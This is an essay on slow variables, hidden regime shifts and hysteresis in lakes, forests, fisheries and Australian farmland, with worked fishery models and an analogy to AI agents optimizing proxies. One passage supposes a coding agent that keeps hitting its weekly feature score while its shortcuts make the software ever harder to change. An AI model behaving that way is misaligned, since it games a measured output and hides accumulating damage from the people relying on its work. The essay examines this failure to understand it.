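# Slow variables and hidden regime shifts as a model for side effects of optimizing agents

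## What are slow variables and hidden regime shifts?

A slow variable changes little from year to year but affects how faster, more visible quantities behave. The depth of the water table beneath farmland is an example. When farmers replace deep-rooted trees with shallow-rooted crops, the crops take up less of the rain, so more of it drains into the ground and the water table slowly rises, bringing salt with it. For years the harvest is unaffected because the roots are still in fresh soil, and a farmer who judges the land by its yields sees a healthy farm. When the salty water nears the surface, the crops fail, and the land can stay poor long after the farmer changes practices.

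Ecologists call a large, persistent change of this kind a regime shift. The shift is hidden if people cannot tell from the output they watch that it is approaching, or even that it has happened. The same thing can happen in a fishery whose managers look only at the annual catch. In principle, it can also happen wherever an AI system pursues a result that is quick and easy to measure and, in doing so, wears down something slower-changing that the result depends on.

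### A ball in a valley

A fast variable, such as this year's catch or yield, responds within the period over which people judge a manager or an agent. Fast and slow are relative terms. A forest that takes decades to mature is slow for a forester with an annual budget but fast compared with the movement of a glacier.

Shallow lakes show how fast and slow variables interact. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes two conditions in which such a lake can persist. In the first, the water is clear and plants cover the bottom. The plants take up nutrients, hold down the sediment and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae. This keeps the water clear, which lets in the light the plants need. In the second, the water is murky and few plants survive. Fish keep the water murky by eating the water fleas and stirring up mud as they feed. Each condition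 is a regime, a characteristic way for a system to behave. A regime persists because of feedbacks, loops in which the effect of a change acts back on its cause.

The slow variable in this case is the stock of nutrients, mainly phosphorus. Water clarity often barely changes as phosphorus builds up, until at some concentration the lake turns murky and most of the plants disappear. That concentration is the threshold, the value of a slow variable at which the current regime stops being stable. Bringing phosphorus back to just below the threshold does not clear the lake, because feedbacks now keep the water murky. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the plants vanished in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose, and came back only in the 1990s, after a long reduction in phosphorus. Ecologists call this hysteresis, when restoring the old conditions is not enough to bring back the old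 regime.

Regime shifts are usually pictured with a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position is the current state of the system, such as how clear the water is, and each valley is a regime. A disturbance such as a storm pushes the ball up the slope, and it rolls back. *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries* (Hughes, Carpenter and colleagues, 2013) adds that human activity changes the landscape itself, altering the depth of the valleys and moving the ridges between them. Slow variables determine the landscape's shape. As phosphorus accumulates, the clear-water valley gets narrower and shallower, but its lowest point barely moves. The ball therefore stays roughly where it was, and someone who watches only the ball learns almost nothing about how the valley has changed.

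Resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb and still stay in its regime, which in the picture is the size of the valley. The safety margin is the distance between the slow variable's current value and its threshold. The two tend to shrink together, but a lake can change regime with some of its safety margin left, because a storm or a disease may knock the ball over a ridge that has already become low. If phosphorus reaches the threshold, the valley flattens out and the ball rolls off without a shock. A shock can also be beneficial. Scheffer and colleagues cite whole-lake experiments in which a drastic, temporary cut in the number of fish returned murky lakes to lasting clear water, provided that the nutrient level was not too high.

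### Two ways for a shift to be hidden

A regime shift can go unnoticed before or after the system crosses the threshold. In a masked approach, the output holds steady while the valley shrinks and the system nears the threshold. A delayed response occurs after the crossing, when the system has begun to move toward its new regime but so slowly that the output still looks normal.

According to Scheffer and colleagues, Caribbean coral reefs approached a regime shift without showing it. Fishing removed the large fish and then the smaller ones that graze on algae. A sea urchin, *Diadema*, multiplied on the algae the fish no longer ate and took over the grazing. When a hurricane broke up the reefs in the early 1980s, the urchins kept the algae down and coral recolonized the gaps, so the reefs still seemed able to recover from severe damage. But the grazing now depended on one species instead of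 several. A disease then killed most of the urchins, and fleshy algae overgrew the coral.

Scheffer and colleagues point out that people tend to focus on the event that set off a collapse, such as a disease, because it is more conspicuous than the loss of resilience. They also cite Lake Apopka in Florida, where a hurricane tore out the water plants in 1947, but changes in the surrounding farmland had been making the lake more vulnerable for a long time. A hidden loss of resilience is therefore hard to learn from even in hindsight, since the obvious lesson is to guard against hurricanes and the slower change is easy to miss.

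Delayed responses are common on grazing land. In the rangelands that Walker and Meyers (2004) discuss, grass carries the fires that kill shrubs. Above a certain density of shrubs, there is too little grass for fire to spread, and the feedback that limited the shrubs disappears. Walker and Meyers note that feedbacks change suddenly at such a threshold, but the visible consequences can be fast, as in lakes, or slow, as in rangelands. A rancher might therefore have years of acceptable grazing on land that is already turning into thicket.

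Hughes and colleagues think that ecologists often confuse the speed of a change with the presence of a threshold. A threshold is a feature of the relation between a pressure and the state in which the system *eventually* settles, however long that takes. After the last ice age, land ecosystems took millennia to finish responding to the warming, long after the ice sheets had melted. A system in smooth, gradual decline may therefore still have a threshold, and may already have crossed it.

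A manager needs to respond differently to the two situations. During a masked approach, the valley still exists, and halting the slow variable is enough to keep it. During a delayed response, halting the slow variable does not stop the ball from rolling. Because the ball moves slowly, though, there may be time to restore the old conditions. If people do so while the ball is still on its original side of the ridge, it rolls back, and they escape the worst of the hysteresis.

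In both situations, whether the change is hidden depends on what people choose to measure. A borehole would have shown the farmer the rising groundwater. Scheffer and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this, because the size of a valley typically depends on things like land use, soil properties, nutrient stocks and the mass of long-lived organisms, which people can monitor and alter far more easily than they can predict a drought. The Stockholm Resilience Centre is more guarded in *Principle 3 Manage slow variables and feedbacks*, warning that the slow variables that matter are often difficult to identify in practice. The two positions are compatible, because a variable such as phosphorus is easy to measure once people know that it matters.

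### Where the idea comes from

Boettiger (2013) traces the idea that ecosystems might change suddenly and without warning to the 1960s and early work by Richard Lewontin, C. S. Holling and Robert May. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes two properties that ecologists had conflated. Stability is the ability to return quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance, with little fluctuation, while resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist. A system can have much of one and little of the other. Insect populations in harsh climates fluctuate widely but survive almost any disturbance, whereas fish populations in the buffered, fairly uniform waters of the Great Lakes were steady but easily destroyed.

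Holling's best evidence came from the fisheries. The catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then fell almost to nothing by the 1950s. The sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built, appeared to trigger the collapse. But there were still very few lampreys at the time, and Holling concluded that decades of heavy fishing had already left the trout with so little resilience that something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

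A catch record can't establish that last claim. Several pressures were acting at once, and Holling conceded that catch statistics exaggerate how abrupt such declines are and that the choice of examples was biased. The lake herring of Lake Erie are somewhat stronger evidence for a second regime. Their population collapsed in the early 1920s, before the lake's water had badly deteriorated, and did not recover when fishing eased.

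The standard goal for a fishery was the maximum sustained yield, the largest catch that a stock can supply year after year. Holling argued from these cases that trying to hold the catch at that level might itself reduce the stock's resilience, until it collapsed after a rare event that it could once have absorbed.

Holling's paper had no explicit division into fast and slow variables. That came with Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, a study of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips fir trees in eastern North America. The budworm is rare for decades and then explodes. It can multiply several hundredfold in a few years, whereas a fir needs seven to ten years to replace its foliage and may live for 100 to 150. So Ludwig and colleagues first held the forest fixed and asked where the density of budworm, B, would settle:

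dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

The first term is growth at a rate r, up to a ceiling K that depends on the supply of foliage. The second term is the loss to predators, which is small when budworms are scarce, because birds then look for other food. It never exceeds β, because birds are limited in number and can eat only so much. The constant α sets the budworm density at which predation starts to level off. For a range of forest conditions, this equation has two stable densities. Predators control the budworm at the low density, while only the food supply limits it at the high one. Between them is an unstable density, which corresponds to the ridge.

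Ludwig and colleagues then let the forest, the slow variable, grow steadily. More branches mean more food for the budworm and more foliage for each bird to search, so K and α both rise. The budworm density, the fast variable, rises only slightly until the low stable density meets the unstable one and disappears. The budworm then jumps to the high density and begins to kill the trees. Its numbers collapse only when the forest has shrunk past a different critical point, which may be far below the size at which the outbreak began.

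The model also explains how spraying insecticide can prolong an outbreak. Partly controlling the budworm keeps the trees alive, and the trees continue to feed the budworm, so both stay at relatively high levels. Ludwig and colleagues link this to the "perpetual outbreak" that followed spraying in New Brunswick. The sprayers were managing the fast variable, the budworm population, but unintentionally kept the slow variable, the forest, in a state where outbreaks persist.

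Boettiger also singles out the budworm study because Ludwig and colleagues came close to predicting the possibility of a sudden shift from the form and timing of the interactions alone. Predicting such a shift required the right model, which researchers usually had only after watching the shift happen. The result is encouraging, but few systems are as well studied as the budworm and its forest.

Carpenter and Turner (2000), in *Hares and Tortoises*, introduced a set of papers on fast and slow variables in the journal *Ecosystems*. In one of them, *Geometric Analysis of Ecological Models with Slow and Fast Processes*, Rinaldi and Scheffer (2000) showed how to use simple graphs to work out how the two interact. They placed the sudden break in the dynamics of the fast variables. In their review a year later, Scheffer and colleagues gathered cases from lakes, reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans.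 They also acknowledged that critics had attacked the first field examples, and that alternative regimes are easier to find in models than in nature.

### From managed ecosystems to optimizing agents

An optimizing agent chooses its actions by how much it expects them to raise some score. A fishing company or a computer program can be one. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that the agent optimizes in place of what people want. For example, a fishing company might maximize the tonnes it lands this year when people want a lasting supply of fish. A side effect is a change the agent causes that is neither part of its objective nor counted in its score. The salt under the wheat field is a side effect of growing wheat.

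AI safety researchers have proposed limiting side effects with impact measures, which are penalties added to an agent's objective for changing the world more than its task requires. Measuring how much an action changed the world requires a baseline state to compare the result with, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing.

Holling's fishery manager, who aims at maximum sustained yield, is already an optimizing agent pursuing a proxy. But the comparison between ecosystems and AI agents still has to be put together from two separate literatures, one about lakes, forests and fish, and the other about the objectives of software. A resemblance between them is easy to find and means little, because many things work well and then fail without warning, including bridges, banks and programs given inputs their designers never tried, and most of these failures have nothing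 to do with slow variables.

Ecosystems are a good model of an AI agent's side effects only if the causes match. The agent's own actions must change a slow variable that sets the conditions for the output on which people score the agent. That output must stay good while the variable changes, so that nobody sees a reason in the score to stop. A regime shift also requires a feedback that becomes dominant once the slow variable passes some threshold and then holds the system in its new state. Without that feedback, an agent can still do serious damage, but the damage builds gradually and does not sustain itself.

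Imagas an example a coding agent that is scored on how many features it finishes each week, where every shortcut it takes makes the software a little harder to change. The slow variable is how hard the software is to change, and the agent might well keep finishing features on time while this gets worse. Only measurement could show whether there is also a threshold beyond which each repair creates more faults than it removes.

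## How can maximizing a measured output lead to sudden collapse?

A fishery with a yearly quota is about the simplest system in which steady output can hide a coming collapse. Let N be the stock of fish, in thousands of tonnes. Left alone, the stock grows until it reaches K, the carrying capacity, which is the largest population the habitat can support. Boats take a fixed catch H every year, so the stock changes at the rate

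dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, uses this equation to introduce sustainable harvesting. Here K is the slow variable. Xepapadeas (2009), in *Modelling Complex Systems*, quotes the ecologist Simon Levin as saying that the growth rate r sets the pace of a population's fast changes, while the carrying capacity K shapes what happens over longer periods.

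With r = 0.4, H = 9 and K = 100, the fish replace exactly the 9 that the boats remove each year at two stock sizes, 65.8 and 34.2. Above 65.8 the fish add less than 9 a year, so the stock shrinks toward 65.8, and between the two sizes they add more than 9, so it rises toward 65.8. This makes 65.8 the bottom of the valley and 34.2 the ridge. Below the ridge the fish add less than the boats remove, and because a smaller stock produces fewer young, each year's shortfall makes the next one larger. A catch of 9 removes 14 percent of the stock at 65.8 but 26 percent at 34.2.

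For any capacity, the two stock sizes are

N = K/2 ± √(K²/4 − HK/r)

and they merge when the square root reaches zero, at K = 4H/r. With a catch of 9 that happens at K = 90, where both equal 45. In a habitat any poorer than that, the fish cannot grow by 9 a year at any stock size.

Now suppose that the fishing gear damages the seabed where young fish shelter, and K falls by 0.2 a year. Solving the equation numerically gives this history:

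| Year | Capacity K | Stable stock | Unstable stock | Actual stock | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 65.8 | 34.2 | 65.8 | 9 |
| 20 | 96 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 62.3 | 9 |
| 40 | 92 | 52.8 | 39.2 | 56.7 | 9 |
| 50 | 90 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 53.6 | 9 |
| 75 | 85 | none | none | 43.7 | 9 |
| 90 | 82 | none | none | 32.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 80 | none | none | 8.5 | 9 |
| 102 | 79.6 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

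The fishery crosses its threshold in year 50, but the boats keep landing 9 a year for another 51 years. The stock declines slowly at first because it lags behind its falling equilibrium, and just past the threshold its natural growth is only slightly less than the catch. It loses its first half over 90 years and the rest in about 11. The catch record looks the same during the masked approach to the threshold, which lasts 50 years, and the delayed response over the next 51.

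The model also has hysteresis. If somebody repaired the seabed overnight, returning K to 100, but left the quota at 9, the stock would recover only if it were still above 34.2, which it is until about year 88. By year 90, the stock would be too small to support that quota and would keep falling despite the restored habitat. A fishing ban would still work, because in this equation an unfished stock regrows from any size above zero.

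### What a larger catch costs in safety

When K is 100 and r is 0.4, a catch of H leaves a safety margin of K − 4H/r = 100 − 10H. The margin is 50 at a catch of 5 and 10 at a catch of 9. It falls to zero at a catch of 10, which is rK/4, the largest catch the habitat can sustain.

Going from 5 to 9 therefore raises the measured output by 80 percent and uses up 80 percent of the margin. If the habitat erodes at the same 0.2 a year, the threshold is 250 years away with a catch of 5, 50 years away with a catch of 9, and already reached with a catch of 10. A manager judged by the catch gets credit for every increase and no penalty for the lost margin. Such a manager can be dangerous just by being good at finding the largest sustainable catch, without being careless or damaging the habitat any faster.

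Clark also points out that that largest catch holds the stock steady only if the stock starts out large enough. With K = 100 and a catch of 10, any stock below 50 shrinks, so one bad year for young fish could start the decline even if the habitat is not eroding.

The most that can be caught is K/10, which falls as the habitat deteriorates, so a quota that was once safe has to come down too. Similarly, Scheffer, Barrett and colleagues argue in *Creating a safe operating space for iconic ecosystems* that a local pressure such as fishing, even if it is safe today, may have to be reduced to keep an ecosystem safe in a worse climate.

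### A threshold that the quota creates

Suppose the manager fixes the fishing effort, such as the number of nets in the water, instead of the catch. Clark writes the catch as qEN, where E is the effort and q, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. Setting qE at about 0.137 gives the same first-year catch of 9. But the stock now settles at K(1 − qE/r), or 0.658K, and the catch at 0.09K. As K falls, the catch drops to 8.1 when K is 90, 7.2 when K is 80, and 4.5 when K is 50.

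This path has no threshold. The catch falls in proportion to the habitat, and the stock recovers when the habitat does. The fish and the erosion are the same as before and only the harvest rule has changed, so the threshold at K = 90 came from the decision to take 9 a year whatever happened, rather than from the fish.

A fishery can still collapse under fixed effort if the ecosystem has a threshold of its own. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) models a fish population whose growth curve lets it settle at either a high or a low stock under the same fishing effort. If effort rises far enough, the high stock level is no longer possible and the population drops to the low one.

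### When the slow variable is missing from the objective

An optimizer might let K run down because K is missing from its objective, missing from its model of the world, unobserved, or discounted. These four causes need different remedies.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about incomplete objectives. They describe the world as a set of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot maximizes a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

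If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's score ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

How bad that outcome is depends on how low the minimum is. The main theorem shows that the robot eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that, for every level of well-being, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. One sufficient condition relies mainly on diminishing returns to each attribute.

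Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four attributes. None can go below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when all four are at 5. If the score counts only revenue and engagement quality, the system drives those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Total value first rises and then falls, so early results would look like a success.

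The theorem shows why an optimizer would keep pushing a neglected variable down. It does not explain a sudden collapse, because it has no thresholds and does not distinguish fast variables from slow ones. It also assumes that the omitted attribute competes for resources with the ones included in the objective, and that the robot optimizes without limit.

The fishery also differs from the theorem in that its catch depends on K, whereas the theorem's omitted attributes contribute nothing to the score. An agent that maximized the total catch over several centuries, and knew the equation, would therefore protect the seabed even if its objective didn't mention it. *The pathology of command and control* (Cox, 2016) mentions a real policy based on similar reasoning, the US Endangered Species Act, which generally protects an indicator species in the expectation that its habitat will benefit too.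 So leaving a slow variable out of the objective is most dangerous when the damage doesn't affect the agent's score, as when salt from one farm surfaces in a neighbor's field.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot keeps every attribute omitted from its score constant, any gain in the score is a real gain. The person can also revise the score at regular intervals, which guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources, works slowly enough between revisions, and is scored on whatever the person currently cares about most. But the person in this model sees the full state of the world before each revision, whereas a fishery manager who looks only at landings would see no reason to revise the score.

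### When it is missing from the model

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Writers on AI safety apply "Goodhart's law" to any proxy that stops tracking the goal when someone optimizes it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal, and that long tails, meaning a real chance of very large gaps, favor the strong form. A fishery that lands its full quota until the stock is gone seems to be an example of the strong form.

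Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe several mechanisms behind the law, and one of them they call a change in regime. If M is the proxy and G the goal, then

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

Someone who has only seen values of M below a can learn the relationship in that range perfectly and still be wrong above a. One of their examples is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. They distinguish this from model insufficiency, where the same relationship holds everywhere but someone has fitted too simple a curve to a narrow range of data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that these failures at the extremes are harder to anticipate than ordinary noise in a proxy, because the behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

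This formula does not quite fit the fishery, because the threshold is in K, which the formula omits, and the proxy stays at 9 on both sides of it. The later *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a case that fits better, in which the model leaves out a regime change that happens under unobserved conditions, and optimization itself creates those conditions. The fishery also resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, in which someone's intervention changes the relationship they were relying on. Their example is a planner who sites windmills using a model of wind speeds and then builds so many that the windmills change the wind.

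Leaving a slow variable out of a model is often sensible. Ludwig and colleagues began by holding the forest fixed, and Xepapadeas presents this as a standard step in analyzing fast and slow systems. Xepapadeas also describes a "myopic" agent, which treats the state of the environment as given when it chooses its action. In the fishery, K changes by 1 percent in five years, so a manager who assumes K = 100 makes good forecasts for a long time, but it is a mistake to keep using that constant for fifty years.

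Leaving a link between variables out of a model can also make a plan look safer than it is. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* compares a model of a harvested resource with a version in which biodiversity affects how well the ecosystem works. In the simpler model, light harvesting was sustainable from any starting point. With the link added, fewer combinations of harvesting and productivity were sustainable, and none was sustainable from every starting point.

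The model may leave out other agents. Manheim uses the term "accidental steering" for cases in which several agents together push a system past a boundary that none could have reached alone. For example, if ten fishing companies each take a catch of 1 and consider only their own boats, each calculates a margin of 90. But their combined catch is 10, so the true margin is zero.

### When nobody observes it

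A manager may know the equation but not the value of K. The catch record doesn't help, because a catch of 9 every year for a century is consistent with either a healthy or a ruined seabed. Under fixed effort, the catch would be 0.09K, so the manager could infer the condition of the habitat from it. Holding the output constant removes the information that would have shown the problem.

A survey of the stock would give only slightly better warning. During the 50 years before the threshold, the stock falls from 65.8 to 53.6, a decline of less than half a percent a year that ordinary good and bad years could easily hide. The obvious solution would be to survey the seabed directly, but Cox reasonably objects that no organization can measure everything about a system it manages, and that it would run out of money trying.

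### When the future is discounted

Even an owner with perfect knowledge might let the fishery collapse. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down future income. At 5 percent, losing all the catches after year 101 reduces the present value of a perpetual catch of 9 by only 0.6 percent, so the owner would accept the collapse rather than give up 1 percent of every year's catch to prevent it. At 1 percent, the same collapse would reduce the present value by 36 percent, and even an expensive repair of the seabed would be worth paying for.

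Clark attributes an older economic explanation of overfishing to the Canadian economist H. S. Gordon. When nobody owns the fish, boats keep arriving as long as there is a profit, and they drive the stock down to c/(pq), where c is the cost of a unit of effort, p is the price of fish, and q is the share of the stock that a unit of effort catches. Cheaper or more effective boats therefore leave fewer fish. In 1973 Clark argued that private ownership would not always help. According to his result, as Struben quotes it in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, an owner who maximizes present value will drive a population extinct if the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum reproductive potential. Struben puts that potential at about 10 percent for the blue whale, so the threshold is a discount rate of about 20 percent.

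For the fish in the worked example, that discount rate would be 80 percent, which is higher than any ordinary business uses. But a habitat such as a seabed or soil that renews itself by 1 percent a year is a poor investment for anyone who can earn 5 percent elsewhere. The same reasoning that favors conserving a fast-growing stock can therefore favor using up the slow variable it depends on.

Clark's result depends on the cost of catching the last fish. Sinn (1982) showed that if harvesting gets more expensive as the stock shrinks, even a species that grows very slowly should not go extinct. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, calculated the most profitable stock for four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy. In all four, it was larger than the stock that gives the maximum yield, so owners who maximized long-run profit would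 leave more fish in the sea than managers who maximized tonnage. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), the three researchers recommended giving individuals or communities secure harvesting rights, so that the people who let a stock rebuild would benefit from it.

This is good evidence that discounting alone rarely justifies wiping out a commercial fish stock. It is weaker evidence about habitat, because what protects the stock is that scarce fish cost more to find, and that cost hardly rises while K erodes and the stock is still large. The protection is also weaker if a population cannot survive below some minimum size. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that in this case a sole owner who starts with a small enough stock does best to harvest all of it, whatever the discount rate. An owner who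 has let the stock fall too far may therefore have no financial reason to save it.

### Removing fluctuations

Managing for a steadier output, rather than a larger one, can also reduce resilience. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argue that an ecosystem becomes less able to absorb shocks when managers reduce its natural range of variation. They call this loss of resilience a pathology. In its worst form, early success leads the agency to forget its original purpose, cut research and monitoring, and concentrate on controlling the system efficiently. Meanwhile, people invest in the steady supply, come to depend on it, and demand more of the same control.

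Cox combined their argument with those of the political scientist James Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson into a causal diagram. In the diagram, a central authority and technical experts simplify a complicated system to one or two measurable outputs. They then reshape the real system to fit the simplified version, which suppresses unmeasured processes that the output depends on. When the output suffers, they treat the symptoms. Cox's example comes from Scott's history of German forestry, in which foresters replaced mixed woods with single-species conifer plantations. After the hollow trees were gone, the foresters put up nesting boxes for birds and released ant colonies they had raised by hand, but they kept planting a single species.

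Cox wanted to make the theory precise enough to test, but the paper does not test it. The examples came from authors who were already critical of central control and would have been less likely to notice successful agencies.

Carpenter and colleagues tested the claim about variation in established models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland. A simulated manager made small corrections each year to offset recent shocks, which reduced the variation that people notice over two to four years. In all three models, the ecosystem then changed regime under less pressure than before. The lake turned murky at lower inputs of phosphorus, the fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate, and it took fewer cattle for woody plants to replace the grass.

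The corrections moved variation to longer periods instead of eliminating it. In the lake, swings shorter than about six years got smaller, while longer ones got larger. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, the tradeoff is exact under a theorem called Bode's law. Long swings are more dangerous near a threshold because a run of bad years keeps pushing the system in the same direction, whereas a single bad year is soon offset by a good one.

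In one version of the fishery model, the manager smoothed the catch. This also raised the average catch slightly, so heavier fishing explains part of the earlier collapse. In another version, the manager smoothed only the environmental shocks and left the harvest rate alone. The collapse still came earlier, so heavier fishing cannot be the whole explanation. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes a similar trade-off between lower variance and a wide safe range in a model of human foragers who move between habitats.

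Carpenter and colleagues also worry that managers who keep an ecosystem within a narrow range never learn how it behaves outside that range, and that suppressing variance may hide statistical signs that resilience is declining. They apply this criticism even to the precautionary principle, because restricting people to actions that have worked in the past also prevents them from learning.

The fixed quota is an extreme case of steadying the output. Because the catch doesn't vary, the effects of every good or bad year show up in the fish stock, which the manager is not monitoring.

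### When the argument for variability fails

Carpenter and colleagues based their result on a small family of models, and they say that no theory as complete as Bode's law exists for nonlinear systems, which include every ecosystem with a threshold. Their simulations also show that the problem depends on the timescale of the control, not on control in general. In the rangeland model, a manager who damped the slow swings and let the grass vary more from year to year kept it abundant at every cattle density they tried.

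Some fluctuations do only harm. In the fishery with a fixed quota, a stock that swings around its average grows less than one that stays there, because growth falls on both sides of the most productive size. The average loss is r/K times the variance of the stock. If the stock varies with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold moves from K = 90 to about K = 94, and the safety margin for a catch of 9 shrinks from 10 to about 6. Reducing those swings without creating longer ones would make the fishery safer. A single shock that could push the stock over the ridge, such as a disease, is worth preventing in any case.

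Variability is therefore worth keeping when it maintains something the system needs, such as a mix of species that cope with different conditions, or when removing it creates longer swings. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is similarly limited to retaining *critical* types and ranges of natural variation.

Reducing control is not necessarily the solution. Cox warns that with no control at all, users would overexploit shared resources, and that private companies simplify the systems they manage just as governments do. Local communities often know their land and water better than a distant agency does, but Cox cites research on groundwater irrigators in Colorado's San Luis Valley and a fishing village in the Dominican Republic as evidence that communities can also choose technical fixes over fundamental solutions.

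## What has intensive farming done to slow variables?

In the fishery example, boats landed a full catch for 51 years after the stock's habitat had passed its threshold. The corresponding gap lasted about a century in the Goulburn-Broken catchment, a farming region of more than two million hectares in the Australian state of Victoria.

### Salt in southeastern Australia

Settlers in Australia's Goulburn-Broken Catchment wanted crops and pasture, and governments helped them produce as much as possible. The state tied water rights to land and sold water for less than it was worth, so farmers irrigated heavily. *Resilience, Adaptability, and Transformability in the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, Australia* (Walker, Abel and colleagues, 2009) reports that clearing removed about 85 percent of the native woodland from the middle of the catchment and 98 percent from the lower part, where most of the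 irrigation is. The slow variable was the depth of the water table, which was originally 20 to 50 meters down.

This system has two thresholds. The first is in tree cover, which determines where the water table will eventually settle. Walker and colleagues put this threshold at about 80 percent cover in the middle of the catchment, and report an estimate that cover fell below it only about a decade after clearing began. The second is in the depth of the water table. When the water table rises to about two meters below the surface, depending on the soil, capillary action starts to draw water upward, and the water leaves its salt near the roots when it evaporates. Salty, waterlogged soil weakens the plants, which then take up less water, so the water table rises faster. That feedback gives the groundwater two stable positions, one deep and one at the surface.

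In a simulation of the region's groundwater that starts in 1860, clearing crosses the tree-cover threshold after about 12 years. People noticed high water tables in a few places in the 1930s and 1940s but blamed local soils and poor drainage. An exceptionally wet quarter-century followed. The heavy rains of 1973 and 1974 raised the water table to within two meters of the surface across more than a third of the irrigation region, damaging orchards and dairy pasture. Investigators later found 274,000 hectares at risk, more than half of the region.

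Clearing made the crisis inevitable, and the exceptionally wet years only brought it forward. When the modelers reran the simulation with average rainfall instead, the water table still reached the surface, in 1984 rather than 1973. The rain had looked like the cause, much as the hurricane did at Lake Apopka.

These dates are somewhat uncertain. Records of early clearing are sparse, so the modelers assumed that settlers cleared a constant percentage of the remaining vegetation each year. The crisis of the 1970s and its extent were observed, but the century-long delay depends on the model and is probably right only to within a few decades.

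The simulation also suggests that if people had stopped clearing in 1912, when the water table was still 10.4 meters down, and had let the trees grow back, the water table would never have reached the surface. If they had waited until 1920, when it was 9 meters down, it would have surfaced in 2006. If they had stopped in 1914, tree cover would return to the safe range by about 2030, but the water table would still surface some 30 years later. This is the hysteresis described earlier. It occurs because tree roots work poorly in saturated soil, so it takes more trees to lower a high water table than to keep a deep one where it is.

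Pumping works faster than replanting, but the longer it is delayed, the more water has to be pumped. In the model, pumps in the lower catchment can hold the groundwater back by removing 250 billion liters a year if they start when the water table is 7 meters below the surface. If they start later, when it has risen to 3 meters, they need to remove about 420 billion. Replanting 30 percent of the lower catchment would cut the pumping almost in half, but only after about 30 years. Disposing of the pumped water is also a problem, because the region may discharge only a limited amount of salt into the Murray River.

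### Pumps in place of trees

The region did not collapse, and it kept its dairy farms and orchards. By 2000 it had invested about 500 million Australian dollars in pumps, drains, more efficient irrigation and other measures. Walker and colleagues describe a growing economy that supplied about a quarter of Victoria's export earnings. The catchment authority judged that the irrigation area's resilience to salt had risen from low to satisfactory between 1990 and 2007, though Walker and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a long drought. In another Victorian irrigation district, around Macalister, West Gippsland CMA (2023) reports that 31,000 hectares were at risk in January 1996 and that the area at risk has since shown a long-term decline, which it attributes to efficient irrigation and better drainage.

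So people can cross a threshold and still keep the output if they can find a substitute for what they removed. Here, machinery does some of the work that trees once did for free. DEECA's *Victoria’s Comprehensive Report 2025* (2025), the state environment department's account of salinity management, records that three pumping and drainage schemes kept 93,375 tonnes of salt out of the Murray in the year to mid-2025. A flood in October 2022 affected 92 percent of the pumps at one of them, Pyramid Creek, and the scheme met only 29 percent of its target in the following financial year, 2023/24.

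Machinery also restores little of the safety margin. Country News' *Salinity threat returns to northern Victoria* reports that after several wet years, water tables in the Shepparton irrigation region, the lower part of the Goulburn-Broken catchment, had risen to their highest levels since 1995 and were within a meter of the surface in some areas. Unlike in the 1970s, the authorities saw the rise coming, because they now check a network of monitoring bores. That network needs upkeep too. DEECA lists bores lost to fire, plowing and roadside mowing, some with no suitable replacement nearby.

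Trees can still reverse the damage locally. In the neighboring North Central region, plantations planted in 2004 have lowered the salty water table beneath them by more than five meters, according to DEECA. Doing the same across the Goulburn-Broken would mean giving up much of the farmland that the pumps protect. Farmers on higher, leakier ground also have no reason to plant trees for the sake of their own yields, because their land is fairly safe from the salt even though it sends a lot of water into the water table.

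### Phosphorus in soil and lakes

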